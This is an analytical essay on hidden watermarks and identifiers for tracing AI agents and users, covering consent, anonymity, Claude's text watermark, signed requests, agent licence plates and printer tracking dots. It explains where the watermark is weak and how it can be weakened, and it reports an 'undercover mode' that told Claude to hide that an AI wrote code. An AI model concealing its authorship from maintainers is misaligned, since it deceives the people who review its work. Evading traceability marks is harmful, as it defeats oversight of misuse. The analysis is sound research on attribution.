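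If every hosted model carried a reliable mark, unmarked traffic would suggest that the agent used an open-weight model or that someone had removed the mark. An investigator could then stop asking developers of hosted models to search their logs, but would be no closer to finding the operator.

Supporters can still argue that the strongest hosted models are worth marking, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model may have to use a weaker one. Keeping the mark secret works better here than announcing it, since an attacker who doesn't know about the mark has no reason to switch. But the gap in capability is shrinking. In August, OpenAI predicted that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face.

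## The case against: users did not agree to be marked

A hidden mark meant to trace resellers or distillers also goes into the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. Opponents raise four objections on these customers' behalf, about the agent's loyalty, the customers' anonymity, later uses of the mark and the unequal burden it creates. A developer can answer some of these objections by limiting what the mark contains or who may read it, but others concern the secrecy itself.

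### Loyalty to the user

The loyalty objection concerns the access that an agent needs to do its work:

1. Users give an agent access to their files and accounts so that it can work for them.
2. A hidden signal uses this access to serve the developer, possibly against the user.
3. Users who do not know about the signal cannot refuse it or withdraw the access.
4. The developer has therefore broken the terms on which users gave the access.

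The first premise needs some qualification. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names several "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh. According to The Decoder, they include Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and end users. Anthropic has therefore not promised an agent that serves only the user. But users can accept that the developer sets limits on an agent without accepting that the agent's software will report on them.

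Supporters reply that users have already consented. Terms of service commonly allow a developer to monitor its service for abuse, and a mark is one way to do that. Banks do not tell customers which spending patterns trigger a fraud check, and few customers expect to approve each rule.

The comparison with banks works for some marks but not for others. A fraud check uses records the bank already holds, whereas the Claude Code marker collected new information from the user's own computer. Consent is even harder to assume for marks in an agent's output. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) points out that a developer's logs stay with the developer, whereas a watermark stays in a text wherever someone publishes it. Users who agree to monitoring on a service have not obviously agreed to marks in the work they take away from it. In a company,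 the person who accepted the terms is often not the programmer whose code carries the mark.

A developer could add a clause to its terms saying that it uses undisclosed measures against abuse. Users would then at least have agreed to some secrecy, but they could not tell from the clause whether the measure was a filter on the developer's server or a number that identified them in everything they published. Their consent would therefore mean little for the more intrusive marks.

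### Whether a model's honesty rules cover its software

Developers publish honesty rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". A passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* says people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, both about the world and about the AIs themselves. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to mislead users, including by deliberately withholding important information.

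These rules, read literally, do not cover the Claude Code marker. They describe how a model should behave, and the marker was in an ordinary program, so Claude made no decision about it. When Anthropic introduced the constitution, it also wrote that it did not intend the text as "a rigid legal document". It would be hard to show from the wording alone that the company broke its own rules.

But the reason Anthropic gives for the rules applies to the program as much as to the model. Suppose a user had asked Claude in May 2026 whether Claude Code was sending hidden information about their computer. Claude could honestly have said it knew of nothing like that, and the user would still have been left with a false belief. It is inconsistent for a company to want people to trust what its models say about themselves while relying on a model's ignorance to keep a secret from them.

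Behavioural watermarks would involve the model more directly. Suppose a secret key helps decide whether an agent checks the inbox or the calendar first. If the user asks why it chose the inbox, an answer that mentions only the task leaves out part of the cause. The agent might not know about the key, and then its answer would be incomplete but sincere. If the developer told the agent about the mark and instructed it to deny that the mark exists, the developer would be asking the model to break the published rules.

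### Anonymity

Whistleblowers, journalists and dissidents sometimes need to publish anonymously. A user-level mark connects what they publish to an account, just as it would for someone committing a crime, so anyone who can read the mark and look up the account can identify them. In *Watermarking & generative AI*, the digital rights group Access Now warns that authorities could use AI watermarks in general to identify dissidents or expose whistleblowers. It considers marks that identify only the model "somewhat less dangerous".

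Secrecy makes the danger worse because people who do not know about a user-level mark will not think to rewrite the text or use a different tool. This may have happened to Reality Winner when she printed a classified report on a printer that added tracking dots.

A mark can have the same effect even when the developer has technically disclosed it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines C2PA, an open standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. WITNESS, a human rights group, supports such records in principle but worries about how governments and companies will use them. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length one of WITNESS's fictional scenarios, in which a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default,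 the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the switch for turning this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. When she tries to send a clip of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file contains her name.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation has kept its name off footage from a conflict zone. The file still identifies the software that produced it, and the same software signature appears throughout the organisation's public archive. Few other people in the region use that software, so a government can guess who filmed the footage. Model-level marks carry a similar risk. A mark identifying the agent built for a newspaper's investigations desk would reveal much more about an author than a mark identifying Claude, which reveals little because so many people use it.

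The best reply is that a developer can look up the account behind a session number only when a court orders it to. A judge could then let the police trace an extortionist but stop a company from tracing an employee who had reported it to a regulator.

This is a good safeguard where courts are independent, but dissidents are often hiding from the government that would seek the order. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the World Privacy Forum, a research group, quotes a warning by C2PA's own drafters that a government that issues digital certificates to all its citizens might use signatures made with those certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. An international developer would also have to decide which countries' orders to obey, and whether to tell the user.

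Court orders also cannot restrain people who identify an author without the developer's help. Aremu and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do this when a developer gives each account its own watermark key. They trained a text classifier on watermarked passages from 16 simulated accounts, then used it to predict which account had produced each new passage. The classifier had no access to the keys or the developer's detector. With 100 training passages per account, it was right 11.3 per cent of the time, not much better than the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. With 4,000 per account, its accuracy rose to 73 per cent. When all the accounts shared one key, accuracy fell to near chance, which means that the separate keys had made the accounts identifiable.

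The researchers ran this text experiment with only 16 accounts, far fewer than a real service has, and one watermarking method. They did not test whether paraphrasing would defeat the classifier. Few people publish 4,000 passages under their own names, so the danger is greatest for those who publish a great deal openly and occasionally publish something in secret, such as journalists. A false match could also hurt someone. In a separate test, the classifier found all 100 passages from a chosen account but also attributed 48 of 1,500 other passages to it.

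People can sometimes prove where a file came from without saying who they are. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes ways to sign files that range from pseudonymous to fully anonymous. But a fully anonymous signature would not help trace abuse, so a developer that wants to trace people must keep some way to link the signature to an account.

### Later uses of the same channel

One objection is that a developer could start with a mark that identifies only the model and later add more information to it, perhaps under pressure from governments or its own business, without users being able to see the change. On this view, anyone who accepts a hidden mark for tracing abuse also accepts the risk that it will one day carry their identity.

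Identifying information can quickly return to a system that has excluded it, as happened with C2PA. The World Privacy Forum reports that early versions of the standard could record "identified humans" as a file's authors. The standard's drafters removed this feature in January 2024, calling it a "philosophical change". A month later, a separate working group began to develop identity records that could go into the same files. Under the standard's guidance, products must get creators' consent before collecting data, but the drafters cannot enforce this. Kate Kaye, the report's co-author, told Fortune (2025) that many people take C2PA for a labelling system and do not realise how much identifying information it may contain.

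*Spymarks, not Watermarks*, an article published on the website brand.io in September 2026, defines a "spymark" as a hidden signal that makes someone's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. Its main example is SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI-generated images, audio, video and text. According to the article, SynthID can encode a database number that leads to a user's name, address or political affiliation. The article cites a Google paper for the claim that one version of SynthID can hide 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough for a 64-bit database number and 72 bits to correct errors.

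*SynthID-Image* (2025) confirms the 136-bit payload for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies. The proposed division into 64 and 72 bits is also plausible. After common edits such as cropping and compression, SynthID-O recovered an average of 99.59 per cent of the bits, or less than one wrong bit per image. A standard error-correcting code with 64 data bits and 63 check bits can correct ten wrong bits. Only the harshest combinations of edits, which left about 14 wrong bits on average, would usually defeat it. Sixty-four bits allow more than 18 billion billion numbers, enough for a company to give every image its own.

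None of this shows that Google identifies users in this way. The paper describes payloads that distinguish between AI models and between the companies that use the service, and the developers left the contents open so that the payload could "serve a variety of purposes". The 136-bit figure is for the partners' version, and Google's own products may use a version with a different capacity. The personal details that the article lists would be in a company's database, not in the image, and an image number would reveal them only if the company had linked them to that number.

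The article's definition is also less precise than it appears. Google has publicly announced SynthID, so the mark is imperceptible but not secret. Google's users may still not know what the payload contains, and the article's case would be stronger if it included a call for Google to publish that.

Still, hidden numbers that lead to a fuller record already exist. The World Privacy Forum describes a system in which a watermark contains a reference to a C2PA record stored elsewhere, so the record can be recovered after a website strips it from the file. If that record includes the author's name, the watermark leads to the name. SynthID is also spreading beyond Google. OpenAI now adds it, together with C2PA records, to images made with ChatGPT, Codex and its API (the interface through which other programs use its models).

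A developer could even turn a model-level mark into a user-level one without enlarging the payload, by replacing the shared key with a separate key for each account. Readers would not notice the change. Aremu and colleagues tested twelve watermarking methods that carry no message. When each of 16 accounts had its own key, someone who held all the keys could match at least 96 per cent of outputs to the right account by trying each key in turn.

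Supporters of marking can reasonably answer that almost any technical system could be put to a worse use, and that critics should judge a developer by what it does. A developer can also make promises that would be embarrassing or unlawful to break. Anthropic's assurance that its text watermark does not identify users also covers the key, which rules out a separate key for each account. Aremu and colleagues want all developers to disclose how many accounts share a key, how long each key stays in use and who can check for the mark. But a developer cannot make such promises about a mark it has not admitted to using.

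### Unequal burden

Capable adversaries can remove a mark or use a service that does not add one. Ordinary users mostly do neither, and some have unusual setups that look like abuse. The mark will therefore flag many harmless people and miss the most dangerous ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes part of this argument about state propaganda. It says governments can develop their own AI models and are unlikely to be "so polite as to watermark" their output. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes the same point about students. A determined cheat can have a second AI reword the text or use a service outside the reach of EU law.

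One reply is that many abusers are careless. Even the well-funded labs that Anthropic accused of distillation left metadata that led to individual researchers. A mark that catches only careless abusers can still be worth having, particularly if it requires almost nothing from the developer.

Both sides can be right, because the share of flagged users who are innocent depends on how rare abuse is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a million users, 10,000 of whom abuse it. If 30 per cent of the abusers are careless, the mark flags 3,000 of them. If only 1 per cent of the other 990,000 users have a setup that triggers the mark, it also flags 9,900 innocent people. More than three-quarters of the flagged users would then be innocent.

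Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer does next. Innocent users suffer little harm if an employee checks each flagged account against other evidence. The harm is considerable if the developer automatically bans them or gives them worse answers, and secrecy makes it hard for them to defend themselves. For example, a researcher flagged for sending requests through a university server could easily explain why they use it, but only if the developer told them that the server was the problem.

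### What changes when a developer announces the mark

Announcing the mark answers most of the loyalty objection, since users can then decide whether to keep using the agent, though they may not have much choice. According to Anthropic's help page, its watermark applies to all text from supported Claude models, including through Claude Code and other companies' cloud services. Other large developers have promised to mark their text too. Access Now argues that people should be able to choose whether their AI-generated content carries a mark, and whether the mark identifies the model or themselves. That would protect users, but abusers would choose to leave their text unmarked.

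Some people object to an announced mark because it affects their words. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) states this objection in its title. thezvi, in *This Is Fine*, replies that readers cannot tell the difference, and that a Google test with a sample of 20 million found no difference in users' feedback. This is good evidence that the mark does not make the writing worse, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a writing tool should choose words only for the writer's reasons.

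The danger to anonymity depends more on what the mark contains than on whether the developer has announced it. A model-level mark with one shared key reveals little about most authors, announced or not. Announcing a user-level mark lets a careful whistleblower avoid it, but the filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario would still send her name with the clip. Announcing a mark can also create a new privacy problem. EFF notes that if only the developer can check for the mark, people who want to test a text must send it to the company, even when it is a private message.

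Once a developer has published what information its mark carries, changing the mark becomes riskier, because a former employee or an auditor could show that the published statement was false. Outsiders still cannot verify the statement themselves while the keys remain secret.

Announcing the mark leaves the unequal burden in place and may increase it, since abusers learn what to remove. It also lets other people use the mark against users. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, expects people hostile to all use of AI to use watermark detectors to accuse others of cheating. A detector reduces every kind of use to "did this use AI at all", he writes, so someone who asked for editing help may look the same as someone who wrote nothing. Access Now gives the example of a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make their writing clearer and then faces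 discrimination because of the label. A covert mark that only the developer could read would not expose that writer to a teacher or employer.

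## The middle view: announce the mark, or identify agents openly

People who take the middle view want to trace misuse but see no need to hide that the mark exists. Some favour an imperceptible mark that the developer announces, as Anthropic did with Claude's text watermark in August 2026. Others would have agents carry an identifier that anyone can check, like a car's number plate. Claude's watermark remains in copied text but contains nothing about who requested it. An open identifier can lead to a person, but only if the operator attaches it.

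### How Claude's text watermark works

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It relies on the many places in a text where several words would work equally well. For example, after "The weather today is cold and", a model could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic explains that with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, and the model may pick "overcast" the next time.

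Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, reconstructs the procedure from Google's method, using a small example. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50 per cent, "overcast" 30, "gloomy" 15 and "cloudy" 5. The software then holds a knockout tournament:

1. It feeds each word, together with the key and the preceding words, into three functions that return 0 or 1. "Grey" scores 1, 0, 1; "overcast" 0, 1, 0; "gloomy" 0, 0, 1; and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0.
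2. It fills eight places in the draw, and likelier words get more places. "Grey" has four, "overcast" two and the other words one each.
3. In the first round, the word with the higher score on the first function wins each pairing. The second function decides the second round, and the third decides the final. A random draw settles ties.
4. "Grey" meets "overcast" in the final and wins, because it scores 1 on the third function and "overcast" scores 0. The model writes "grey".

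The preceding words change at every step, so the functions return new scores each time and do not favour the same word throughout.

To check a text, the detector needs the key and the functions, but not the model or the user's prompt. It recomputes the scores for every word and takes the average. In unmarked text each function returns 1 about half the time, so three functions should give an average of 1.5 per word. Words that have won a tournament score higher on average. With Raschka's illustrative threshold of 2, one version of a sentence passes with 2.23, and another, with two words changed, fails with 1.71. In practice a single sentence would be far too short, even with the 30 or more functions Raschka expects real systems to use. Anthropic's description doesn't give the number of functions or the threshold.

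### Where the watermark is weak

The tournament leaves a trace only where the model could plausibly choose more than one word. In a simplified version with one function and two places in the draw, a word that takes both places scores 1 half the time, just as in unmarked text. If two different words take the places, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. When the model gives two words equal probability, the places go to different words half the time, so the winner scores 1 in 62.5 per cent of cases. When the model gives one word a 99 per cent probability, the figure is only about 50.5 per cent. For a result five standard deviations above chance, the detector would need about 400 of the evenly split choices or 255,000 of the near-certain ones. Extra functions reduce the amount of text needed, but near-certain words still contribute very little.

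The watermark is hard to detect in factual writing because many words have no correct alternative. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Proofread text is also hard to detect because Claude has chosen only the corrections. Code mostly has to be exact, so the watermark appears mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

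The watermark's weakness in code matters a great deal for agents, which do much of their work through code and short commands. If Hugging Face's attacker had used a model with this kind of watermark, the company's log of the attacker's actions might have contained little text that could be tested for it.

Anthropic also lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, whose text may lack a reliable watermark if somebody changes settings that control how freely the model chooses among likely words. A person who builds an agent on one of these models can therefore weaken the mark without editing any text. As of 3 December 2026, the list had 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the warning did not apply to the other 13.

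Users cannot turn the watermark off. Anthropic introduced it to comply with an EU rule, but applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that companies using Claude to tidy up or translate their press releases would put an AI signature on human work. This is more likely for translations, because Claude chooses every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, the detector will often find too little of the mark to give a positive result.

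### What an announced mark gives up

Claude's watermark contains no user data, so it cannot identify a culprit by itself. If the police test an extortion letter and learn that Claude probably wrote it, they can ask Anthropic to search its stored conversations for the same wording. This might work if Anthropic still has the conversation and the extortionist has not rewritten the letter. The company has already shown that it can search hundreds of millions of transcripts. But it would be these records that identified the account, since the watermark would only have told the police which company to ask.

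That still helps someone who would otherwise have to contact every developer, if they can use the detector. The detector is in private preview, open to approved organizations, including educational institutions and European civil society groups, and to selected companies that EU law requires to check their own Claude output. Anthropic's examples do not include companies that an agent has attacked, so a victim might have to ask the police or a researcher to run the test.

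A developer could keep more of its ability to trace misuse by announcing a user-level mark and publishing the rules for looking up the account behind it, but anonymous authors would still be in danger. Anthropic's choice of a model-level mark protects them but gives up most of that ability.

### Signed files and signed requests

For files, Anthropic uses an open identifier instead. When Claude produces a PNG, JPG or SVG image, it attaches a C2PA credential, a signed note in the file's metadata stating that Claude may have made or processed the file. Any software that supports C2PA can read it. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a web page that reads the credential in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. This avoids EFF's privacy objection to detectors that only the developer can run. But because the credential is in the metadata, a screenshot or a change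 of format can remove it. Like the watermark, it contains no information about the user.

Web requests need an identifier too, and the existing ones are poor. Browsers and other programs usually identify themselves with a User-Agent string, which anybody can copy. Sites also look at internet addresses, but an agent on a rented server uses the cloud company's address. Meunier and Major therefore propose a system called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests.

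Under their draft, an agent adds three headers, or labelled lines, to each request. One gives the web address where the service publishes its public keys, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third contains the signature. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then recognise the service on later visits. Sites know the service by its web address, so it can replace its keys without losing its reputation.

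The signature may cover too little to prove misuse. It must cover the name of the site and the service's own web address, but it need not cover the page that the agent asked for or the data that it sent. Anyone who has seen a signed request can therefore attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. A dishonest site could even add the signature from a harmless visit to a record of an attack. The service can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a digital fingerprint of the data, but the draft makes these additions optional. Fingerprinting also has a drawback, because agents would have to hold back data that they could otherwise send as a stream.

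Even a signature that covers everything identifies only the service, so a site cannot tell which of a cloud browser's customers was behind a request.

### Identifiers for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier. An instance corresponds roughly to one user's session. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. The developer can link it to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

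They illustrate this with a hypothetical phone scam. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents through different AI companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a phone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could instead trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

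This kind of tracing requires the instance part. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on decentralised identity for agents, calls a model fingerprint a "partial identifier" because all agents that run the same release share it, and relies instead on a separate cryptographic identifier for each agent.

An open identifier in a single web header can hold hundreds of bits, far more than a developer could hide in an agent's choices during one task. The developer can make each agent's number so long that two agents will almost never share one by chance, and add a signature that exposes any reading error. These measures largely prevent false attribution caused by accidental misreading, but they don't protect a user whose ID somebody has stolen. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may not have the expertise to defend themselves, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive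 evidence.

These proposals have had little testing. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to judge whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

### A licence plate for agents

A driver's number plate is public, but a passer-by who writes it down does not learn the driver's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use this comparison for what they call identity binding, the linking of an agent to a person or company. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it when needed for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be allowed to ask for it and how the system would work in detail. One possible design has five steps:

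1. The operator proves its identity to a registry, which issues a random number and a signed certificate for it.
2. The operator's systems attach the number and certificate to each request that the agent makes, and sign the whole request.
3. The site checks the signatures and stores the request. It now knows that the registry can identify the operator, but not who the operator is.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the stored request to a court.
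5. If the court finds good reason, it orders the registry to name the operator.

The AI company could run the registry for its own customers, since it already has their account details. The first part of the number could identify the company publicly, and only linking the number to an account would require a court order. Such a plate would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had attached it automatically to all traffic leaving its test systems, at a point the agents could not bypass, because an escaped agent might well omit a plate it was supposed to attach itself.

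A permanent number would create a privacy problem. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that outsiders could record IDs over many interactions, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites. An agent that books someone's travel, orders their medicine and answers their messages could reveal a great deal about them, even if nobody opened the registry. The registry could prevent this by issuing a different number for each site. A shop would still recognise an agent that had misbehaved there before, but could not match its records with a pharmacy's.

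Group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, give more privacy. Every registered operator has its own private signing key, but sites check all the signatures with a single public key. A valid signature proves that some member signed the request, without showing which one. Two signatures from the same member look unrelated. Only someone with a separate secret key, called the opening key, can identify the signer.

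| Type of plate | Can a site recognise a returning agent? | Can two sites compare their records? | Who can name the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent number | Yes | Yes | The registry |
| A different number for each site | Yes | No | The registry |
| Group signature | No | No | Whoever holds the opening key |

The extra privacy of group signatures makes bans harder for sites to enforce. A shop cannot tell when an agent it banned comes back, so it has to ask the registry to cancel the operator's membership. A different number for each site therefore seems better for most commerce. A group signature would suit a site where even a record of repeated visits is sensitive, such as one that gives legal or medical advice.

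Group signatures can also limit the registry's power. Designers can split the opening key between the registry and a court, so that neither can identify a signer without the other. In some schemes the operator creates its own private key and never shares it, which prevents the registry from forging the operator's signature. This would partly answer sceptics who suspect an AI company of faking a mark with its own key.

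But no signature scheme can make the courts independent, and a registry of everyone who uses an agent would attract both hackers and governments. Chan and colleagues (2025) accept that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. The 2024 paper recommends starting with activities that can do serious harm, such as making large payments or contacting people. Even for these, it recommends that services admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do.

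### When operators leave the identifier off

Number plates work partly because the police can stop a car without one. A website often cannot tell that an unregistered visitor is an agent, since the agent may be using an ordinary browser, and someone planning an attack will not register.

Chan and colleagues reply that the services an abuser needs can demand an ID. A telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without one, and a bank could refuse a large transfer. That would be a real obstacle to the scam caller in their example. But the company first has to tell agents from people, and CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use for this, are becoming less reliable. If they fail, the company may have to ask human customers for proof of identity too. People who run their own models would also need a simple way to get an ID, or they would be shut out along with the abusers.

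Registration does not guarantee that the registered name is correct. A court order for one of the distillers' fraudulent accounts, for example, might have produced only a false name. An operator could also borrow someone else's ID. A registry would therefore have to check identities more strictly than AI companies now check their customers, which would cost more and make a leak of its records more dangerous.

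Even legitimate operators sometimes prefer to leave identifiers off. Claude Code normally adds a co-author line to commits and a "Generated with Claude Code" footer to pull requests, which ask a project's maintainers to accept a change. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code on 31 March 2026. Developers found that the program had an "undercover mode" for removing these labels.

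finisky, in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, describes what it did. The mode removed the co-author line and the footer, and took the model's name out of the background information that Claude received. It also told Claude to keep certain things out of commit messages, including the codenames of unreleased models, internal project names and any hint that an AI had written the code. The instructions ended with "Do not blow your cover."

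Undercover mode was only in the version Anthropic built for its own staff. Scientific American's account does not mention this limit, so a reader could easily conclude that the program was hiding its role in writing every customer's public code. For staff, the mode was on by default and turned off automatically only in about twenty to thirty private repositories (stores of code) on a fixed list. Employees could force it on but not off.

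finisky reads this as a precaution against leaks. If the mode came on by mistake, a commit would lose a label. If it went off by mistake, the name of an unreleased model could end up permanently in a public project's history. On this reading, it made sense to give employees no way to turn it off.

Scientific American quotes Alex Kim, an independent developer who accepted the need to hide codenames but objected to the rest. "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing," he wrote. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

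finisky's own findings give Kim some support. The ordinary co-author function already substituted a public model name when it did not recognise the model, so Anthropic could have protected its codenames and kept the line. The instructions also gave a co-author line naming Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, as an example of what not to write. Protection against leaks therefore does not fully explain the mode, although a company might remove everything simply to be safe.

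But Kim's wording goes a little too far, because the instructions that finisky describes told Claude what to leave out of a commit and did not tell it to claim to be human. If the commits appeared under an employee's name, maintainers also had someone to hold responsible for the code, but they could have assumed that this person wrote it without help. Any project that wants to know which contributions came from an AI has to ask its contributors, because a missing label doesn't show that the code was written without AI.

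### Websites that turn identified agents away

Companies that make shopping agents have a commercial reason to avoid open identifiers, because shops can use them to block the agents. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that can find and buy products for its user. Before Perplexity released it, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

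Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the complaint alleged, among other things, that Perplexity's assistant had entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Perplexity appealed, with support from digital rights groups and technology organisations. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a group that develops open AI models, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

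The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only sent the browser instructions. The user, rather than Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool. The court said it was not setting a general rule for AI agents, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that an agent whose own servers contact the site might get a different result. Amazon could still enforce its terms of service.

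On 10 September, the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In its August opinion, the court had said that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that data from its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see users' passwords.

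This case supports both sides. Perplexity had good reason to think that an honest label would get its assistant blocked. But Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, Muse carried no label. Hiding may therefore protect an agent less than its developer hopes, at least against a company with Amazon's resources. A small website would find unlabelled agents much harder to detect, and would gain more from signed requests.

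An agent's licence plate could show that a registry can identify its operator without revealing the brand. Amazon could not then use the plate to single out Perplexity, but a victim would no longer see at once which AI company to call. Amazon could also still turn away every agent with a plate. Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

Developers are more likely to identify their agents if sites offer something in return. The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues would let agents skip CAPTCHAs if they present an ID. Their 2025 paper suggests separate channels where agents could work faster and make more requests than they can on pages designed for people. A shop that wants agents as customers might offer these benefits. Amazon has less reason to, having told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

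## What printer tracking dots and canary traps achieved

Few people have tried identifiers for AI agents, but printer makers, film studios and employers have been hiding marks in documents for decades. Tracking dots identify the machine that printed a page. In a canary trap, each recipient of a document gets a slightly different version, so a leaked copy reveals the leaker. Both methods have caught people, though popular accounts sometimes overstate the mark's role beyond what the evidence supports.

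### Twenty years of undisclosed dots

Xerox pioneered the dots in 1984 to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to forge banknotes, according to *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey of forensic methods. Canon developed similar marks at about the same time, and other manufacturers followed. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, later admitted that it had made a deal with selected manufacturers.

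Specialists could have learned about the marks from a US patent granted in 1996 or from a forensic journal's 1999 report on a banknote case that involved Canon's technology. No rule required manufacturers to tell their customers, and most customers did not know about the marks until October 2004, when news reports described how the Dutch railway police were using printer codes to investigate a gang suspected of forging tickets. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* reports that members of the Dutch parliament then asked the economics minister to name the manufacturers and explain the secrecy. That November, PC World's *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* cited Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox, who said some printers had been adding the dots for decades.

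The dots had therefore escaped wide public notice for about twenty years, although anyone with a blue light and a magnifying glass could have seen them. A year later, EFF worked out how to read the dots from Xerox's DocuColor printers by comparing test pages it had asked supporters to send in. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced the result in October 2005 and reported that Xerox had said only the Secret Service could read the dots.

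### How to decode a page

A DocuColor printer repeats the same small grid of dots all over the page. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, in which each position holds a yellow dot or is empty. The top row and the left-hand column are used to check for errors. In each of the other columns, the remaining seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom, and the reader adds the values of the rows that have dots. About ten columns contain useful data, for a total of roughly 70 bits, more than twice what a developer would need to number a billion users.

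EFF published one pattern before it knew how to read it. The page came from a DocuColor 12 in a San Francisco copy shop. The rules in EFF's *docucolor.cgi* (2005), the decoding program that it released later, give these values:

| Column | Rows with dots | Total | Meaning | Extra dot in top row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute | No |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour | Yes |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day | No |
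| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month | Yes |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) | Yes |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, digits 1–2 | No |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 05 | Serial number, digits 3–4 | Yes |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, digits 5–6 | No |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, digits 7–8 | Yes |

The copy shop's printer, serial number 21052857, therefore printed the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right.

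The dots in the top row make the number of dots in every column odd. The left-hand column does the same for every row except the top one. Suppose a speck of dirt in column 6 looks like a dot in the row worth 8. The day would then read 29 instead of 21, but column 6 would have four dots and the row would have six. Both numbers are even, so the error must be where that column and row cross, and the program can correct it.

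This parity check detects accidental misreadings but not forgeries. The DocuColor code has no secret key, so anyone who knows the rules can write a false date and serial number with the correct parity.

### Whether the dots caught counterfeiters

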